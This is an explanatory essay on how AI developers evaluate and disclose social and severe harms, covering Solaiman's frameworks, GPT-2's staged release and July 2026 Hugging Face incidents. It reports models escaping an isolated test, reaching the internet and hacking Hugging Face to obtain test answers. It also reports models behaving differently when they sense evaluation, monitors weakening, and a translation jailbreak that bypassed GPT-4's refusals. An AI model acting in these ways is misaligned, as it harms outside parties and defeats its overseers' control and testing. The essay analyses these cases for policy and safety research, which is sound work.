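Even measurements of a physical quantity such as energy depend on what the evaluator includes. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Solaiman pointed out at the Stanford workshop that environmental evaluations often cover only the carbon emissions from training, testing and deploying a system. They tend to leave out the energy used to manufacture the hardware, and manufacturing also affects natural resources such as water. A developer could therefore publish an accurate carbon figure that omits much of the environmental damage.

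### How often developers report social impacts

Imperfect tests are of some use if developers run them and publish the results. The best figures on whether they do come from the EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, 248 sources from after release, and interviews with ten people at organisations that build models. Of the post-release sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 combined a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models. Solaiman is one of six authors listed as advisers, and the study uses the seven technical categories from her 2023 guide.

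In each category, the team gave a report 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

The team chose its sources in a way that exaggerates this gap. It found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each kind of harm, so those papers were included because they contained one, while developers' release reports counted even if they contained none. The 0.77 figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The quarterly averages for the 186 release reports, weighted by the number of models, come to about 0.56, so the higher figure probably includes reports that developers published later. By either figure, developers' reports average less than a vague mention per category.

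Reporting is much worse in some categories than in others. Only 15 of developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) mention the labor of labelling data and moderating content. Outsiders rarely provide this information because they can't see a company's contracts. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, and Meta's reporting on it was much vaguer for its most recent release than for its early Llama models. The trend is less clear across all developers, though. The average for bias in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.09, the highest since early 2023, although it is based on only eleven models.

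Hugging Face averages 0.43, below Anthropic (0.51), OpenAI (0.74) and Google (1.30). It scores zero for disparate performance, privacy and moderation labor. Its head of policy helped write the guide, but the company has not followed it closely in its own releases. To their credit, Reuel and colleagues published these scores and disclosed that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

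The interviews suggest that the gaps have several causes. One person at a company said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather publish nothing than look bad. Offensive content gets the most attention, partly because it can embarrass a company in public. Privacy and moderation labor also lack good evaluation methods. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but missing methods are unlikely to explain the collapse in environmental reporting, since developers had done such reporting before.

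The study measures whether developers report a test and in how much detail, so a detailed account of a bad test can still score 3. It also leaves out evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so it cannot show whether developers report severe risks more fully than social ones. It has at least reached readers on the safety side, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, cites both this study and the 2023 guide.

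### Methods that both fields use

**Red teaming**, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful results, is common in both fields. Solaiman praised an event at the hacker convention Def Con in August 2023, where community college students learned red teaming. She told the Lords committee that many people can be trained to contribute their life experience and knowledge of social science. Such testers are good at finding insults or stereotypes that engineers would overlook, but without specialist training they may be unable to tell a dangerous answer about biological weapons from nonsense.

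The two kinds of harm also need different amounts of evidence. One set of working instructions for a weapon is enough to show that a model's safeguards can fail, but a single unflattering description of a woman shows little, because bias is a difference in how a model treats groups over many cases. A red team can suggest where to look for bias, but measuring it requires counting how often the model treats groups differently.

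Outside evaluators can be more candid than developers about both kinds of harm, but some evaluations depend on the developer more than others. Anyone who can send questions to a model can run a simple bias test and publish the result, but a judgement about severe risk may need internal documents. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger that its models might act against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company with a veto can block a damaging review, so the published reviews may be more favorable than the full set.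 Outsiders who study moderation labor also depend on the company, because the facts they need are in its files.

**Documentation** transfers more easily. A model card, the standard information sheet for a released model, can include both a bias score and the result of a weapons test. Solaiman told the Lords committee that there are no explicit requirements for what model cards must include, which helps explain the low scores that Reuel and colleagues found. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes an open tool that gathers published results and shows where they are missing. The tool can't force developers to fill those gaps, but it could put pressure on those who care about their reputation. Full disclosure suits social harms better, however, because detailed records of a bias test help other researchers check it, while those of a successful weapons test might help someone build the weapon.

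**Monitoring after deployment** differs most between the two. For social harms it mostly means studying people over months or years, as Solaiman proposed for effects on employment, while for severe risks it can mean watching the system itself and stopping it within seconds. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one advanced AI system review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. The institute warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

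A model may recognise that it is being tested, which also complicates evaluations of severe risk but hardly affects measurements of electricity use or wages. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, but sometimes it seems to. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

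A model that suspects it is being tested could distort the results of a bias test as well as a test for severe risks, and the sentences in WinoBias would be easy to recognise. But an employer's records can later show how the model treated real applicants, and the employer can then stop using it. With severe risks, the first clear evidence that a model behaves well only when it suspects a test may be the harm that the test was supposed to prevent.

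## Release decisions that weigh both kinds of harm

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains what OpenAI and its partners did during that time.

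| Stage | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | The updated report and code for detecting GPT-2's writing |

The team expected larger versions to write better, so it used what it learned from each size to decide about the next.

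To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed abusing GPT-2, but few seemed to have the skill, and the team found nobody writing code for spam or phishing. The forums revealed little about state-backed groups, which Solaiman and colleagues thought were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model. To test one severe misuse directly, partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it quickly learned to produce text consistent with each ideology.

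Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University studied misinformation by having GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article. They picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts and asked people whether the results were credible. About 66% found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible, compared with around 75% for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. This was useful evidence for the last release decision because it suggested that the largest model would add little to the danger from the versions already public.

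OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy in a test where half the passages were machine-written. Its flags would be less reliable where machine-written text is rarer. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 passages are machine-written, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine-written passages and wrongly flag 495 written by people, so about five in six of the passages it flags will be human-written.

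In the same document, the team reports that the two largest versions associated the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity, and that the two showed no statistically significant difference in gender, race or religious bias. Holding back the largest version therefore didn't protect anyone from these biases once the 774-million-parameter version was out.

Misinformation, extremist propaganda and stereotypes thus appear together, but they affected the decision differently. Fear of misuse determined the release schedule, while the findings on bias went into a model card with advice for users. Solaiman and colleagues say that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of a release, but they name no finding about bias that would have done so. They do count the research on bias among their reasons for confidence in releasing the last model.

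GPT-2 was also far too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the release decision involved weighing social harms and serious misuse, but not loss of control. Solaiman later argued that careful releases of weaker systems set a precedent for stronger ones.

### The criticism in 2019

Many machine learning researchers disliked the staged release. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and others complained that academics couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. Solaiman and colleagues do not address the charge about publicity, but they believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted the talk of misuse on forums. If so, OpenAI's warning had attracted some people interested in misusing the model.

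Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar model called GROVER, made a more technical case for openness. They argued that releasing large generators would help defenders, because the largest GROVER could recognise fake news written by GROVER models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. They had a better reply in their own experiments, where the best detector for GPT-2 was based on RoBERTa, a different type of model that doesn't generate text. The detector learned from samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI could publish without publishing the model.

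Replication was a harder problem, because a staged release delays access only until somebody else publishes a similar model. While OpenAI still held back its largest model, students at Brown University published one like it, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could rebuild GPT-2 from what was already public.

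Nobody can show that the delay worked. OpenAI found little misuse, but that could be because the delay helped or because the danger was small all along. The better defence is that delaying unnecessarily would have been easier to correct than releasing too soon, because OpenAI could not recall a model that people had downloaded.

### From one line to three kinds of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put the options on a line from closed to open:

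1. *Fully closed:* nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
2. *Gradual or staged:* the developer releases it in steps, as with GPT-2.
3. *Hosted:* people use it through the developer's own interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. *Cloud-based or API:* other people's programs can send it requests, as with GPT-3. (An API is a connection between programs.)
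5. *Downloadable:* people can run the model themselves, as with Meta's OPT-175B.
6. *Fully open:* everything is public, including the training data, as with BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers built together.

When a developer releases a system more openly, outsiders can audit it more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over what they do with it. With more closed releases, a few rich companies decide how the system behaves and whose values it reflects. Solaiman tells developers to weigh malicious use and harmful social effects together, along with who can audit a system and who is accountable for the harm it does.

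Staged release fits awkwardly on this line because it describes when models come out, not how open they are. GPT-2 was released in stages, yet anyone could download the first model on the day it came out. A leak can also disrupt the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing its weights, or parameters, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. A larger weakness is that the line doesn't show how hard a system is to use. Some downloadable models need machines that few universities own, while a hosted model may need only a web browser.

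Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, try to repair this by separating availability from access. A system is available if its developer has released it. Access also depends on three other things:

- *Resourcing* is whether people can afford to run it. Meta lets anyone who accepts its licence download Llama 3.1 405B, but the processors needed to run even a compressed version cost at least $200,000 in early 2025.
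- *Technical usability* is whether they have the skill, or an interface that makes skill unnecessary. Chat windows opened language models to people who can't program, including some who wanted to do harm.
- *Utility* is whether the system does anything useful for them, for instance in their language or with images.

The same change can often be both a benefit and a risk. Free computing credits, for example, help researchers with little money, but abusers can use them too. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, co-wrote the paper. His involvement shows that someone concerned with catastrophic risk thought the framework was worth working on, though a footnote warns that authors need not endorse every part.

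### A model that learns a new language

Low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from, show how the framework works. In the 2025 comparison, Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, while DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, lists about 70, including Amharic, Bengali and Zulu. A model that writes good Amharic lets millions of Ethiopians use and build AI systems in their own language. It also helps attackers who speak Amharic, in places that may have few people or tools to monitor them. Solaiman and colleagues point to social media, where such gaps in monitoring have had dire results.

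In a hypothetical case, a company's hosted model gets a million requests in English and a million in Amharic, and 1,000 of the requests in each language are harmful. The company's filter stops 95% of the harmful English requests but only 60% of the Amharic ones, because it learned from fewer Amharic examples. It therefore lets through 50 harmful requests in English and 400 in Amharic.

The company could withdraw Amharic support, but that would block 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. It could instead pay Amharic speakers to improve the filter. If the filter then stopped 90% of harmful requests, the number getting through would fall from 400 to 100. The company would then be deciding what to pay for before launch, which is easier to settle than a dispute about openness. If it published the weights instead, it could not filter what people did on their own machines, so the improved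 filter would protect only those who used the hosted version.

The example also connects the two research fields more closely than the paper does. In 2023, researchers at Brown University showed that translating a forbidden request into a language such as Zulu often got past GPT-4's refusals. An attacker can do this without speaking Zulu. Poor coverage of a language is unfair to its speakers, and it also creates a security risk for everyone else. The framework lists such effects but gives no weights for comparing them, so two careful companies could reach opposite decisions about Amharic.

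### Researchers' access and an employer's interest

Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked Solaiman at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee whether the arguments for both open and closed models were simply commercial self-interest. Solaiman's answer included advice to be sceptical of industry. The fear she reported among social researchers extended to access "even through simple APIs", according to the committee's transcript. These researchers also depend on a company that may dislike their results.

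*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors who publish unflattering results need not fear losing access. This would help people who test for dangerous abilities as much as people who test for bias, but only if companies had to follow the board's decisions.

Solaiman's advice applies to her own employer, Hugging Face, which earns most of its money from cloud services for AI developers, according to SiliconANGLE. Those services are worth more when there are more open models to run. Nvidia, the company's prospective owner, has a similar interest. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue because large customers such as OpenAI and Microsoft are developing their own chips. Employees who join Nvidia could share in a retention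 programme worth up to $1 billion, according to PYMNTS. Solaiman might be among them, but the programme can't have influenced papers she wrote before the deal.

A reader could discount Solaiman's view without thinking her dishonest, because an employer's interests can affect which problems seem urgent. Her answer to Baroness Harding dealt with what researchers lose when they lack access. On the same panel, Adriano Koshiyama of the auditing company Holistic AI described open facial recognition software that academics had repeatedly shown to be biased by race, gender and age. People were still using it, and nobody had fixed it. Openness had allowed academics to show the bias, but it hadn't led anyone to correct it.

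The record of her employer, Hugging Face, gives another reason for caution. She told the committee that the company can take models down from its platform. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face hosted thousands of models for imitating real people, many clearly meant for making sexual images. More than a week later they were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. When Transformer sent the company a list of links, it removed some of the models and left others. Even prompt removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, as the 2025 paper on access acknowledges.

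Solaiman recommended the staged release of GPT-2 three years before she joined Hugging Face, so her interest in controlled release did not begin with her present job. She and her colleagues also wrote in a 2025 paper that abusers can run open-weight models where nobody can monitor them, which is awkward for a company that hosts such models. Companies that sell closed models profit from arguments against open release, so a regulator who discounted only Hugging Face's views would end up favouring them.

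How much readers discount Solaiman's view should therefore depend on the claim. Her salary doesn't matter when she lists a trade-off, because anyone can check whether it exists. But Hugging Face benefits from a generous judgment of whether a platform's safeguards work, so regulators should want evidence on that from someone else.

### Two tests in July 2026

Two events at Hugging Face in July 2026 are good tests of these frameworks. How the frameworks apply to them is my inference, and Solaiman may see both events differently.

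On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to test how well they could exploit software flaws, and was running them in an environment meant to be highly isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They included a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual safeguards.

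*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) uses the word "rogue", as many people did. OpenAI, the organisation at fault, said the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. That is different from rebellion, but the models still attacked a company. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report and an assessment by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research.

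The release gradient fits this event poorly. It places fully closed systems at the end where developers have the most control, but the prototype was fully closed when it did its damage. The 2025 framework covers what people can do with a system they have obtained, but in this case the system itself gained access to other people's computers. Neither framework covers containment during testing. The event also weakens the argument that the same decisions shape both kinds of harm, because a model that escapes during a test can do serious harm before anyone has decided whether to release it.

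In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a lesson in favour of openness, saying that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Some evidence supports him. Analysts switched to a Chinese model because of the guardrails on commercial models, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*, and Willison argues that this unequal access to models hurts defenders. Solaiman's advice about industry applies to her chief executive too. The evidence is a good reason to give defenders capable models and let outsiders inspect dangerous tests, but not to publish the prototype, since anyone could then have run it without refusals.

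The second event involved Hugging Face, which hosts Spaces, small apps that run a model in a web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics tested the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces on a picture of a clothed woman, generated with AI to avoid harming a real person. With one simple instruction and no tricks, seven of the nine returned an undressed version. The investigators also set up their own Spaces and monitored the requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

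Nine models and one picture are enough to show that a person with no technical skill could easily find a tool for abuse, but too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole platform. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress cited the finding in a July 30 letter to Hugging Face and pointed out that Spaces work directly in a browser.

The 2025 framework does much better here than the gradient. Under the gradient, a downloadable image model is already released, so a hosted app would seem to add little. In the 2025 framework, the app changes a great deal because people can use it without skill or an expensive processor. Solaiman and colleagues had warned 17 months earlier that people were using simple apps built on image models to make sexual images without consent, including images of minors.

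Hugging Face also had more control over Spaces than over downloaded models, because the apps run on its own platform. Its policies forbid such images, yet AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Hugging Face could run a similar test before it lists a Space. That would also be a release decision, made by the host long after the developer decided to release the model.
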